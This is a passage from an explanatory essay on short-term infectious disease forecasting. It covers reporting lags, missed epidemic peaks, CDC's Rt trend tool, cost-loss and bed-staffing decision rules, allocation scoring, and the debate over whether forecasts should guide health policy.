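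forecast / outcome = e^(Δβ × d)

Here Δβ is the drop in β, 0.08 in this case, and d is the number of days between the drop and the forecast date. If β had dropped on day 21 instead of day 7, the forecast for day 28 would have been too high by a factor of only 1.8.

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows how many people are infectious on the day of the forecast. In practice, infections are reported late because people first develop symptoms and then seek a test. CDC's *Rt*, a guide to the reproduction number, puts this lag at days to weeks. Suppose it is ten days for everyone. Infections from day 7 then appear in the reports on day 17, and through day 16 the reports look exactly like those of a growing epidemic.

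A forecaster who publishes on day 16 will therefore estimate that 2,610 people are infectious that day, when the true number is 1,270. The one-week forecast will be 3.6 times too high and the four-week forecast 19 times too high. In the formula, d counts the days since β changed, even if no one has noticed the change, so a reporting lag increases the error just as a longer horizon does.

Day 17 is the first day on which any model could detect the change. New infections fell at once from about 400 a day to about 270, so that day's reports will be almost a third below the trend. But a holiday or a late file could also cause one low day, so a careful forecaster will want more data. The first full week of reports on infections that occurred after the change ends on day 23, sixteen days after people changed their behaviour. A team that averages β over the last ten days, as the MechBayes team does,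 would still include three days from before the change. Its estimate of β would be 0.204, which implies a plateau, while infections are already falling by 2 percent a day. Real lags also differ from person to person, which spreads the drop in reports over a week or more and makes it harder to see.

### Whether anyone can forecast a peak

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, argue that nobody can precisely forecast the peak or the end of an epidemic that is still expanding, even with perfect data. They add a compartment to the SIR model for susceptible people in lockdown. People enter it at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, for example because they have essential jobs or ignore the rules. The share of people still exposed to infection eventually settles at p/(p + q), and the lockdown ends the growth only if

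R₀ × p/(p + q) < 1

If the left side is above 1, the lockdown slows the epidemic for a while, and then it grows exponentially again at a lower rate until too few people are susceptible. The case curve bends downwards in the first weeks either way, so forecasters cannot tell from the bend whether a peak is coming.

Their estimates for Spain in March 2020 show how hard it is to tell from early data whether active cases will peak. They put β at 0.425, q at 0.062, p at 0.007 and the rate at which people recover or die at 0.021 per day. With these values, active cases would eventually grow by about 2 percent a day, but if p were 0.002, they would peak about two months after the lockdown began. Yet on 29 March, 18 days into the lockdown, active cases would be growing by 13 percent a day with the higher p and 12 percent with the lower, and their numbers would differ by only about 7 percent. Reporting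 errors that month were probably larger than that.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March and estimated a 26 percent chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. Active cases did peak, around 18 April. However, the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, while the forecast assumed the earlier, weaker measures, so the outcome doesn't show that 26 percent was too low. Forecasts made after the peak were not much better at longer range. Reported numbers moved away from the most likely path after about two weeks, and the possible dates for active cases falling below 1,000 spanned about three months.

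To rule out bad data as the cause, Castro and colleagues also generated noise-free data from their own model, using values for which the lockdown fails, and fitted only the growth phase. The possible paths still varied widely. But the fit gave a 97 percent chance that the lockdown would fail, which was the right answer to the question that mattered most. So their argument is strongest for epidemics near the threshold, as Spain's was, and weaker for those well away from it. Their test was also easier than real forecasting, because the fitted model was the one that had produced the data, an advantage real forecasters never have.

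"The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast" concludes that "only probabilities of different outcomes can be confidently given". Its objection is to precise dates and numbers, so it doesn't apply to a forecast that gives a 26 percent chance of a peak. But that probability holds only if policy and behaviour stay as the modeller assumed, and one epidemic can't show whether 26 percent was the right figure. Checking that takes many waves. The COVID-19 record covers many, and in it outcomes fell outside most models' intervals too often.

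### Late in one epidemic, early in another

Bayer, Fintzi and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-parametric modeling of SARS-CoV-2 transmission in Orange County, California*, fitted a compartmental SEIR model with deaths to data from tests, deaths and an antibody survey. Three quantities could change every week: the basic reproduction number, the share of infected people who die, and how strongly testing favoured infected people. The team then made retrospective forecasts one and four weeks ahead for every week of the pandemic's first year.

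The one-week forecasts of deaths were precise and well calibrated. The four-week forecasts were good in stable periods and poor when the rates were moving fast, as in the winter wave of 2020–21, and forecasts of the share of positive tests followed the same pattern. The model's assumptions help to explain this. The prior for the weekly step in the logarithm of the basic reproduction number centres on a standard deviation of 0.05, which allows a typical change of about 0.10 over four weeks. Between October and the peak of the winter wave, the estimated reproduction number rose from about 1 to nearly 2. If it did so evenly over about twelve weeks, its logarithm rose by about 0.23 in each four-week period, more than twice the typical change under the prior.

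Bayer and colleagues acknowledge that in real time they would have gotten the epidemic's direction wrong in some weeks, but say they would have corrected the error within a couple of weeks at most. They consider this acceptable because officials would wait for several consistent forecasts before acting. That describes officials' behavior reasonably well, but an epidemic growing at a rate of 0.06 per day more than doubles in two weeks.

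Their analysis also shows why the end of that wave was so hard to foresee. The wave ended abruptly in January 2021, which they attribute to both a change in behaviour and accumulated immunity. They estimate that between 33 and 62 percent of residents had been infected by the end of February. With a basic reproduction number of 2, infections stop growing once half the population is immune. So even with an antibody survey and data from the whole wave, their estimate is too wide to show whether immunity alone would have stopped the epidemic.

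Forecasters made the opposite mistake in Germany in 2024–25. Schienle reports that many models in the German hub predicted that hospital admissions for severe respiratory infections would start falling in late January, but admissions peaked in mid-February. The hub's real-time forecasts were well calibrated overall and mostly beat simple reference models, so their good average scores hid an error of two to three weeks in the date of the peak, which hospitals most wanted to know.

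One possible cause is the assumption that R(t) drifts back towards 1, which improves forecasts elsewhere. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) makes this assumption by giving the logarithm of R(t) a Gaussian process with a mean of zero. In the worked example, a similar drift gives 2,280 infectious people on day 28, much closer to the outcome of 1,000 than the 5,370 from a constant β. But if nobody had changed their behaviour, 5,370 would have been right and the drifting forecast less than half the true number.

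Curves can also look too flat because of how forecasters summarise them. Suppose a model produces three equally likely epidemics that peak in weeks 3, 5 and 7. Each has 300 admissions in its peak week, 200 in the weeks on either side, 100 in the weeks beyond those and 50 otherwise. The median for any single week never exceeds 200, although all three epidemics reach 300. Each median is a fair summary of its week, but a hospital that treats the highest point of the median curve as the expected peak will prepare for too few patients. A planner who needs the height or date of the peak should ask for the distribution of that quantity, which modellers can calculate only from whole simulated epidemics, not from the separate weekly quantiles that hubs collect.

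US forecasters had a similar problem that winter. In *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, Shemetov and Weber (2025) review the season for the Carnegie Mellon University team that submits CMU-TimeSeries. They found that nearly all forecasters, including other teams', tended to predict a decrease whatever the epidemic was doing, and they attribute this to bias in the data. Incomplete first counts are one likely source of that bias. Most of the team's error on influenza came in the peak phase, between the first and last weeks in which a state's admissions were above half their maximum, partly because error scores grow with the number of admissions.

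### Signals that arrive earlier

Data that respond sooner would allow earlier detection of a change. In the worked example, cutting the lag from ten days to five would let the model detect the change on day 12 instead of day 17. It would not improve the forecast made on day 0, because there was no change to detect that day.

Emergency department visits have the best evidence behind them. When Shemetov and Weber added three data sources to their forecasts of admissions, emergency visits improved the scores more than Google searches for symptoms or virus levels in wastewater did. They also ran the same model on the final, corrected data, and it generally beat every other model by a good margin. So a large part of the error that winter came from not knowing the current situation, and better nowcasts could reduce it.

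Virus levels in wastewater can change before people feel ill, and they don't depend on anyone seeking a test. CDC's *Release Notes & Frequently Asked Questions* lists reasons why these levels can also fail to match the amount of illness. Influenza virus in sewage may come from animals or from the milk of infected cows. Sewage samples miss waste from septic tanks and nappies, which probably explains why they don't always match emergency visits for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), an infection that is most severe in babies and older adults. A fall in wastewater levels two weeks before emergency visits drop gives forecasters an early warning, but if visits keep rising, they have to decide which data to trust.

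Mobility data respond fastest, because people's movements change on the same day as their contacts. But Drake and colleagues found that the link between mobility and transmission in US states weakened within weeks in spring 2020. Mobility data can therefore fail to show a change in the epidemic's direction that has another cause.

Data from other places and age groups can also warn of changes that have not yet happened locally. PopHIVE's *What's the latest in respiratory virus trends?* (2025) explains that RSV usually starts in the southeastern United States and spreads north and west over the following months, and that in each place it tends to reach children a few weeks before adults. In October 2025, health records and Google searches both showed the rise beginning in Florida. A forecaster in a northern state could use this to anticipate an upswing, but not to predict when it would peak.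 The bulletin also noted that federal data had been paused since late September, so forecasters who rely on a data source need a plan for when it is unavailable.

### What CDC's trend tool detects

In October 2026, CDC promoted a website that it said could identify outbreak peaks earlier than before. The gain was two to three weeks for states and up to a week and a half for communities, according to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026). Halliburton's *CDC launches new respiratory virus tracker to predict local outbreaks* (2026) links the claim to a page that CDC first published in 2024.

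CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* (2024) gives the probability that infections are growing now, meaning that R(t) is above 1. CDC labels the epidemic "growing" when this probability is above 90 percent, "likely growing" from 75 to 90 percent, "not changing" from 25 to 75 percent, and "likely declining" or "declining" below 25 percent. CDC warns that the labels indicate only direction, not the burden of disease. For example, Halliburton reports a probability of over 99 percent that influenza was growing in Missouri in October, yet hospitals there had admitted only 34 people with influenza in the first week of the month.

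Some of the local detail was also already available. CDC says it began publishing trends for groups of neighbouring counties in June 2026, and it was already showing them for COVID-19 in August. Influenza estimates had stopped for the summer and were due to return with the new season.

The method starts from daily emergency department visits. A statistical model corrects the latest days for late reports and extends the smoothed trend two weeks ahead. The method then shifts the whole series back by the average time from infection to visit, which is about 5 days for influenza, 8 for COVID-19 and 10 for RSV, and calculates R(t) from the result. The estimate for each area also uses data from neighbouring areas, weighted by how many people commute between them. This makes estimates for small places more stable, and an early rise in a city can raise the estimates for the towns around it.

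The tool's estimate of today's influenza infections is a forecast of visits five days from now. If the transmission rate β drops today, visits won't reflect the drop for about five days, and the tool will keep labeling the epidemic "growing" until then. Smoothing delays the change of label further, because the model treats a sudden drop partly as noise.

A gain of two to three weeks is still plausible if CDC is comparing the tool with watching admissions. Someone watching admissions needs at least one lower week to recognise a peak, and CDC cautions that late reports may affect the latest two weeks of hospital data. With the five days between infection and visit included, a peak in influenza infections would become visible about three weeks or more after it happened. On that reading, the tool helps people recognise a recent peak sooner, but it does not forecast a peak two weeks ahead while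 infections are still growing.

The published evidence does not show how large the gain is. In its description of the method, CDC says that in the 2024–25 season it matched or exceeded the previous method at predicting visits one week ahead. That tests short-term accuracy, not how early the method found peaks. A 2024 evaluation in CDC's *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* examined changes of direction, but it used the previous method and covered only COVID-19 in the United States and New Mexico between April and October 2024. In its *Partnership Spotlight*, CDC says the trend categories gave early notice of the rise in May. For decreases, it says only that the categories confirmed that falling visits reflected falling transmission. The evidence of early notice is therefore for upswings, whereas the October claim is about peaks.

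A convincing test would record when each method first detected each past peak and count its false alarms. Without that count, a method could look better by signalling peaks too readily. Many of the German models predicted a turnaround two to three weeks before it happened, and a test that rewarded only earliness would have favoured them.

### Wider intervals and past seasons

A forecaster who can't predict a turn can widen the interval to allow for one. The random walk used earlier, with a daily standard deviation of 0.01 in the growth rate, gives a 95 percent interval of 1,000 to 28,700 infectious people on day 28, so the outcome of 1,000 is right at its lower edge. Doubling the standard deviation would put the outcome well inside the interval, but the interval would then run from about 190 to 153,000, which is too wide to be of any use to a hospital. It would also widen the one-week interval,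 which was already wide enough, from 1,230–1,880 to 1,000–2,310.

A forecast is more useful if it puts a probability on the turn itself. A forecaster who thinks there is a one in five chance that people will soon cut their contacts, as in the example, can give an 80 percent chance of about 5,370 infectious people on day 28 and a 20 percent chance of about 1,000. The weighted average, about 4,500, describes neither possibility. Past waves are the natural source for the 20 percent, but it is hard to estimate from them because each place has had only a few, and people and governments reacted differently each time.

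Influenza has a longer history than COVID-19 and a regular season, so data from past years should help more. Shemetov and Weber found that their model improved greatly when they trained it only on weeks from the same part of the year, and that a simple mixture of the historical pattern and a straight-line trend did surprisingly well. But they had usable admissions data from only two earlier seasons, and 2024–25, the worst season in 15 years, looked quite different from both. The historical pattern did more harm for COVID-19, where it greatly overestimated admissions at the start of the season in states that had no winter wave.

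Influenza rose early in autumn 2026, again testing how well knowledge of past seasons helps forecasts. Epic Research's *Influenza Season Is Here Early This Year* (2026) reported 140.6 influenza visits per 100,000 patients in the week of 13 September, a level that the two previous seasons did not reach until early November. A model based on the calendar would forecast little influenza in September and would probably treat the rise as temporary. A model based on the level of illness would place the epidemic seven weeks ahead of schedule and forecast an early peak, although an early start does not guarantee one. CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) found that activity was still increasing nationally in the week ending 21 November.

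The date of the peak varies for other viruses too. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* notes that peak timing has differed between years, and that RSV admissions in 2025–26 peaked unusually late, at the end of February. Past seasons can therefore make a forecaster almost certain that a winter wave will turn within a few months, but they help much less in predicting whether it will turn in the next four weeks.

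## From a forecast to a decision

Forecasters often cannot tell whether a wave will turn in the next four weeks, but a hospital may have to decide today whether to open an extra ward. The decision depends on the probability of a surge and on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so the model with the best accuracy score doesn't always lead to the best decisions.

### Whether to act

Suppose an extra ward costs 200,000, and a surge without it would cause a loss of 1 million in harm to patients and emergency spending. Assume for now that the ward prevents the whole loss. If the probability of a surge is p, doing nothing costs p × 1,000,000 on average and opening the ward costs 200,000, so the hospital should open it when p is above 0.2. With a cost C and a loss L, the rule is to act when

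p > C/L

At a probability of 0.25, the hospital should prepare even though three out of four preparations will be unnecessary. The hospital manager's earlier forecast had a median of 60 admissions and a 50 percent interval from 48 to 74. If the hospital can cope with up to 74 admissions, there is a one in four chance that it will need the ward, but a manager who looked only at the median would leave it closed.

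Now suppose that surges follow 30 percent of situations like this one, but an overconfident model gives a probability of 0.05. The hospital does nothing, at an expected cost of 300,000, when it could have opened the ward for 200,000. A forecast of 0.21 would also have been too low, but the hospital would have opened the ward and lost nothing by the error. An error in the probability matters only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the threshold. Most COVID-19 models had intervals that were too narrow, so planners should expect errors like the 0.05 forecast.

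The threshold also depends on how well the measure works. If the ward prevents only half of the loss, it saves 500,000 in a surge, and the threshold rises to 0.4. Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield (2023), in *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic*, write the same rule as a cutoff of 1/(1 + w), where w is the net benefit of acting when the danger is real divided by the cost of acting when it isn't. For the fully effective ward, w is 800,000/200,000, or 4, and the cutoff is again 0.2. A policymaker who cannot estimate the harm in money may still be able to choose w. Bilinski and colleagues use the label "better safe than sorry" for a w of 2, which gives a cutoff of one third, and "don't cry wolf" for a w of 0.5, which gives a cutoff of two thirds.

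The forecast doesn't show how much the ward would help, because a model can predict well without estimating the effect of an action (*Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, 2026).

### When the least accurate models were the most useful

Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, applied the threshold rule to old FluSight forecasts. They imagined a health department that decides at the start of each influenza season whether to prepare for a severe one, defined as a season in which visits for influenza-like illness peak above 6.6 percent of all doctor visits. Their Value Score compares the department's average costs under three policies:

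Value Score = (E_b − E_f) / (E_b − E_p)

E_f is the cost of following the model, E_b the cost of following the historical frequency of severe seasons (0.32), and E_p the cost with perfect foresight. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score means the department would have done better to ignore the model.

With the costs from the hospital example, a department that relied on the historical frequency would have prepared in all seven seasons tested, at a cost of 1.4 million. A model called CU-BMA gave a probability above 0.2 in two seasons, including 2017–18, the only severe one. Following it would have cost 400,000, against 200,000 with perfect foresight, so its Value Score is 0.83. The historical frequency was easy to beat here, because never preparing would have cost only 1 million.

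Gerlee and colleagues averaged the Value Score over cost-loss ratios from 0.05 to 0.95. Only CU-BMA (0.47) and ReichLab-KDE (0.06), which forecasts purely from past seasons, had positive averages. In the original FluSight evaluation, which used a version of the logarithmic score, these two models ranked second to last and last among those compared. The test included only one severe season, so its result depends heavily on the probability that each model gave in the autumn of 2017. It is therefore weak evidence that CU-BMA is the better model, but it does show that rankings by the Value Score and the logarithmic score can differ sharply.

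Part of the reason is that the usual scores treat forecasts that are too high and too low alike. Gerlee and colleagues prove that if the outcome and two forecasts are normally distributed, and one forecast is too high by the same amount as the other is too low, both have the same expected WIS and logarithmic score. If the two forecasts lead to different actions, however, the high one costs

L × (C/L − p)

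more than the low one, where p is the true probability. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.2 and a true probability of 0.3, the high forecast is 100,000 cheaper. With a true probability of 0.1, the low forecast is cheaper by the same amount.

### How much to prepare

Often the question is how many beds to staff. Suppose that a missing bed costs nine times as much as an unused one. Adding one more bed wastes 1 unit if demand turns out lower and saves 9 units if it turns out higher, so it is worth adding beds until the chance that they will be enough reaches 90 percent. The hospital should therefore staff to the 0.9 quantile of the forecast. In general, the right quantile is

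cost of a missing bed / (cost of a missing bed + cost of an unused bed)

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to decide how many copies to buy each morning.

The manager's forecast is roughly bell-shaped on the log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.32. If each admission needs one bed, the forecast's 0.9 quantile is about 90 beds. The table gives the average loss from several staffing decisions when that forecast is correct, counting an unused bed as 1 and a missing bed as 9.

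| How the hospital chooses the number of beds | Beds staffed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the correct forecast | 60 | 92 |
| 0.9 quantile of the correct forecast | 90 | 43 |
| 0.9 quantile of a forecast with the right median but half the spread | 74 | 54 |
| 0.9 quantile of a forecast that is 10 percent too low throughout | 81 | 46 |

Staffing to the median more than doubles the cost, even though the median is exactly right. The overconfident forecast raises the cost by 26 percent, while the forecast that is 10 percent too low raises it by only 7 percent. An ordinary score would hardly separate these two forecasts, whose average CRPS on the log scale is 8 and 5 percent worse than that of the correct forecast. A hospital in this position should check whether past admissions exceeded a model's 0.9 quantile in about one week in ten.

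The WIS separates them poorly because it covers a wide range of cost ratios. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* that each quantile of a forecast has its own score, which corresponds to a staffing problem with a particular cost ratio, and that the WIS averages these scores with equal weight. It therefore gives as much weight to a hospital that would rather run short than waste a bed as to one with the opposite preference.

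The ratio is a judgment, and it changes the answer a good deal. In a nurse-staffing example, *Collective Wisdom* (2025) sets the cost of a missing nurse at 2.5 times that of a surplus one, a figure from earlier work. With that ratio, the manager would use the 0.71 quantile and plan for about 72 beds instead of 90. *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions* (2026) uses the same method over a much shorter period. It first subtracts the beds that the emergency department has already requested, then weighs the cost of an idle bed against that of a patient who waits in the department after doctors have decided to admit them.

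*Forecasting ward-level bed requirements to aid pandemic resource planning* reports that the upper limit of a statistical model's 95 percent interval was about twice as accurate as the capacity that hospital staff had planned for COVID-19 wards. That limit is the 0.975 quantile, which is the right number of beds to plan for only if being one bed short is 39 times as bad as having one unused. The limit's greater accuracy doesn't show that the hospital chose the best number of beds.

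An unused bed can also delay other patients' care, on top of the wages of the people staffing it. During the pandemic, hospitals postponed operations and other treatment to keep beds free. *A stochastic programming approach for dynamic allocation of bed capacity* points out that when an expected surge didn't arrive, other patients had lost that capacity for nothing. If each empty bed means a cancelled operation, a ratio of nine to one may be far too high.

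### Dividing a limited supply

Sometimes an agency has to divide a fixed supply, as when a government allocates ventilators among several states. The allocation score of Gerding and colleagues measures how useful a forecast is for making that division.

Each place gets an amount xᵢ, and the amounts add up to the supply, K. To minimise the expected unmet need, the agency should choose amounts that leave every place with the same forecast probability of running short. If one place had a 30 percent chance of a shortage and another a 10 percent chance, moving a ventilator from the second to the first would reduce the expected unmet need. The amounts are therefore the same quantile of each place's forecast, at whatever level uses up the supply. Once the actual needs, yᵢ, are known, the score is

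allocation score = Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ) − max(0, Σyᵢ − K)

The first term is the total unmet need, and the second is the part that was unavoidable because the supply was too small. The score is therefore the unmet need that perfect foresight would have prevented, and lower is better.

Gerding and colleagues give an example with two places, here with the numbers multiplied by ten. The forecasts of patients needing ventilators are exponential distributions with means of 10 and 40. For such forecasts the best division is proportional to the means, so 100 ventilators are split into 20 and 80. If 10 patients in the first place and 100 in the second then need a ventilator, 20 in the second go without. Perfect foresight would still have left 10 without, so the allocation score is the difference, 10. With only 50 ventilators, the split is 10 and 40, and 60 patients go without. No other division would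 have done better, so the score is 0.

A forecast with means of 20 and 80 would lead to the same division and get the same score. The allocation score depends on how need compares between places, so it does not penalise a forecast that is too low by the same factor everywhere, whereas the WIS would penalise that forecast in every place.

Gerding and colleagues tested the score on the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's forecasts of daily hospital admissions, made 14 days ahead during the Omicron wave of 2021–22. They supposed that an agency had to divide 15,000 units of a resource among the 50 states and Washington D.C., with each admission needing one unit. They also scored a division by population, which uses no forecast. The table shows some of the results, first for 3 January 2022, near the national peak, then averaged over 13 weeks. Lower is better for both scores.

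| Forecast or rule | Allocation score, 3 January | WIS, 3 January | Average allocation score | Average WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 873 | 159 | 389 | 70 |
| Division by population | 865 | – | 464 | – |
| CU-select | 669 | 133 | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 129 | 526 | 67 |
| Persistence baseline | 1,175 | 170 | 594 | 93 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 | 643 | 112 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 | 1,473 | 155 |

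On 3 January, JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS of ten models and the third-worst allocation score. Its forecasts were closer to the outcome in many states, but they would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were too low almost everywhere, but they reflected the differences between states better and had the best allocation score. Those low forecasts would still have been dangerous for a Florida hospital deciding how many beds to staff.

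The two scores ranked the models more similarly over the whole period than in that single week. Among the nine models with complete records, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.83. The main exception was JHUAPL-SLPHospEns, which ranked first on the WIS and fourth on the allocation score.

More important in practice, only the hub's ensemble, and no individual team's model, did better than dividing by population, and it did so by 16 percent. Omicron reached most states within a few weeks, which probably made population a good guide to need. A forecast should help more in a wave that hits one region first. It also helps most when the supply is close to the total need, because with far too much or far too little, most divisions lead to about the same shortage. Gerding and colleagues suggest averaging the score over a range of supplies when the agency doesn't know how much it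 will have.

The exercise is hypothetical, as they stress. Not every patient needs a ventilator, and the score doesn't measure whether the division is fair. The exercise also assumes that the allocation doesn't change how many people fall ill, so it doesn't apply to vaccines. The teams were trying to do well on the WIS, and some might have done better on the allocation score if they had known that someone would use their forecasts to divide a supply.

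### Other measures of usefulness

Marshall and colleagues start from the error that a user can tolerate. They choose a threshold, δ, beyond which a forecast is useless, and score a median forecast x of an outcome y as

min(|x − y|/δ, 1)

A perfect forecast scores 0, and any forecast that misses by δ or more scores 1. The score for a prediction interval is the interval score times α/(2δ), again capped at 1. The Weighted Contextual Interval Score is the average of these scores over the median and all the intervals.

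In their test on 42 Maryland hospitals, δ was the number of beds a hospital could add or remove before the date being forecast, estimated from its past changes in capacity. If a hospital typically changes its capacity by 3 beds a day, δ is 21 for a one-week forecast, and a median that is off by 12 beds scores 12/21, or 0.57. A second test covered the hub ensemble's four-week forecasts of admissions by state, from May 2021 to May 2022. The forecasts were much less useful when admissions were rising or falling fast, and their usefulness varied more over time than between states.

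Because the score always lies between 0 and 1, officials can compare a small hospital with a large one, or a quiet month with a surge. The choice of δ deserves more scrutiny because, under this definition, a forecast is most likely to count as useful at hospitals that can change their capacity quickly, which need forecasts least. The score also treats ten beds too many and ten too few as equally bad. Marshall and colleagues warn that it is not a proper scoring rule, so it suits a review of past forecasts but shouldn't be used to decide a competition.

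In 2022, CDC rated the COVID-19 risk in each area as low, medium or high, using fixed thresholds for cases, admissions and occupied beds. The thresholds didn't correspond to particular death rates. Fixed thresholds also become outdated because the link between admissions and deaths changes. In the summer of 2022, for example, admissions rose but deaths stayed lower than in earlier waves. Bilinski and colleagues, who judge risk ratings by the costs of false alarms and missed warnings, re-estimated every week how the three indicators related to deaths three weeks later. They rated an area as high risk when the probability of more than one weekly death per 100,000 people exceeded the user's cutoff. Their ratings predicted deaths and intensive-care use better than fixed thresholds did, and admissions alone often worked as well as all three indicators.

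An agency that publishes one forecast for many users can't know all their costs. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) proposes the Murphy diagram, a graph that plots each forecast's average score at every possible decision threshold. If one forecast's line is never above another's, every user should prefer it, whatever their costs. If the lines cross, the better choice depends on the user's threshold, and a single ranking would mislead some users.

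### Whether there is time to act

Even a perfect four-week forecast has no value for a decision about an action that takes eight weeks.

Reporting delays shorten the useful horizon further. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* (Lutz, Huynh and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in FluSight's early years. CDC published the data for week 50 in week 51, and teams used them for forecasts in week 52, so a forecast "four weeks ahead" covered a week only two weeks away. A hospital that needed three days to decide and ten days to open a ward would have had one day to spare. FluSight now counts horizons from the current week.

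A hospital may do better to wait for a better forecast if it has another way to respond quickly. Suppose it could hire agency staff for 350,000 as soon as a surge began, and this would also prevent the whole loss. With a 30 percent chance of a surge, waiting would cost 105,000 on average, compared with 200,000 for opening the ward now. In a surge, having the ward open would save only the 350,000 for agency staff rather than the 1 million loss, so the probability of a surge needed to justify opening it early rises from 0.2 to 0.57. Early forecasts are therefore most useful to hospitals with no quick alternative.

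*The Power of Modeling in Emergency Preparedness for COVID-19* (Safavi, Prestipino and colleagues, 2021) describes how Massachusetts General Hospital matched its methods to the time each action needed. Early in the first wave, a compartmental model gave scenarios for the peak many weeks ahead, from 75 to 301 intensive-care patients. That range is too wide to decide how many nurses to call in, but the hospital could check whether its plans for beds, ventilators and protective equipment would cope with 301. The actual peak was 177. To decide when to open each surge unit, the hospital used forecasts of occupancy over the next 14 days. These gave enough notice for patients to arrive gradually while staff learned to work in unfamiliar spaces, without leaving units empty for long. Over two months, the average error for total occupancy was 2.8 percent. The paper doesn't compare this with a simple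 baseline, and total occupancy changes slowly, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy came from the model.

Actions that take longer to carry out need longer forecast horizons, but forecasts get worse as the horizon grows. *Assessing the performance of real time epidemic forecasts* concludes that forecasts of the 2014–15 Ebola epidemic in part of Sierra Leone may have been good enough to guide decisions a few weeks ahead, but no further. For bluetongue, a livestock disease, *Spatio-temporal machine learning for multi-horizon prediction of bluetongue outbreaks* recommends using predictions five to six months ahead to prepare, not to trigger interventions directly.

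A health department can also shorten the time an action takes. If a hospital trains ward nurses in the summer and stores the equipment nearby, it might open a surge unit in three days instead of ten. It could then act on a one-week forecast instead of a two-week one.

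## Arguments for and against basing health policy on forecasts

The argument for using short-term forecasts in health policy rests on four claims:

1. Every plan already assumes something about the coming weeks.
2. People can check an explicit forecast against the outcome, but they can't check an unstated assumption.
3. One to four weeks ahead, the best forecasts are more accurate than assuming that nothing will change.
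4. Some decisions, such as how many beds to staff, depend on the difference.

If all four claims hold for a particular decision, ignoring the forecast is hard to justify. Critics have a serious objection to each claim and can cite many examples from the early months of COVID-19.

### Whether planners can do without a forecast

Hospitals make implicit forecasts when they set rosters. Keeping the usual roster assumes ordinary demand, and copying last week's assumes that demand will stay the same, which is the persistence baseline. The main objection to basing policy on forecasts is that planners can prepare for the worst without estimating how likely it is. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) make this argument from the history of pandemics in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*. One new pandemic can kill more people than all the earlier ones combined, so past death tolls have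 no stable average to forecast. Taleb and his colleagues cite the Dutch, who build dykes for extreme sea levels rather than average ones, and want governments to act while an outbreak is small and cheap to control, without waiting for better data.

They also show why a single number can mislead when infections grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's error in the growth rate is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.02 per day. The mean of the possible outcomes is then 1 percent above the median after 7 days, 17 percent above it after 28 days and five times the median after 90 days. The choice between mean and median makes little difference for next week's forecast, but three months ahead it matters more than almost anything else in the model. The extreme variation that Taleb and colleagues measured is in the final tolls of whole epidemics, and it is of little use for predicting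 a hospital's admissions next week.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that precaution also requires probabilities. Taleb and colleagues accept that some warnings are frivolous, and separating these from serious ones requires judging how likely each danger is. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, similarly ask whether a government should prepare for an event with a 0.1 percent chance, or a 0.001 percent chance, and at what cost.

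This reply is convincing for hospitals, which would never perform planned operations if they prepared for the worst every week, but it is weaker for the first weeks of a new virus. When early control is cheap and the possible loss is enormous, almost any plausible probability of that loss justifies acting, so a forecast adds little. Ioannidis and colleagues also call immediate "better-safe-than-sorry" responses legitimate until better data arrive, so the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest.

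### What went wrong in early 2020

Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, wrote the paper with two statisticians. They list forecasts that they think were badly wrong and led governments to overreact. The table shows six of them.

| Forecast | Date | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| New York might need up to 140,000 hospital beds | Spring 2020 | About 18,600 patients in hospital on 10 April, as the use of intensive-care beds began to fall |
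| Tennessee would need 15,500 beds at a peak around 19 April | 3 April | Within days, the same model's figure fell to 1,232 |
| Lifting restrictions in Georgia over the next month could result in over 23,000 deaths | 24 April | 896 deaths in a month |
| The US would have 350,000 deaths by the end of June if states reopened | 3 May | About 122,700 deaths |
| The US would have 3,000 deaths a day on 1 June | 4 May | 731 deaths that day |
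| The US would pass 200,000 deaths in September | 10 June | It did, late that month |

None of these forecasts, as quoted, came with a probability or a range, and several were scenarios or worst cases. The comparison for Georgia is doubtful because the one-month period in the original statement applied to lifting restrictions, not necessarily to the deaths. The last forecast was on the list because daily deaths dropped soon after it was made, but it turned out to be right.

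But some short-term forecasts were also far too high. The Tennessee forecast, made about two weeks ahead, was probably more than ten times too high. The forecast of 3,000 deaths a day, made four weeks ahead, was four times too high. In both cases, forecasters had a few weeks of poor data on a new virus and published a single number.

Ioannidis and colleagues are especially critical of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). Its forecasts of intensive-care beds on 31 March were far too high for New York at first and later too low, and they showed a peak in California that never came. Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, replies that the IHME model had many problems and shouldn't be taken to represent more serious models, and he blames the news media for sometimes reporting it uncritically. This is fair to other modellers, but it doesn't help officials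 much, because in March 2020 they had no track records for judging which model to trust. IHME's compartmental model later forecast deaths better than the persistence baseline, though its intervals were still much too narrow.

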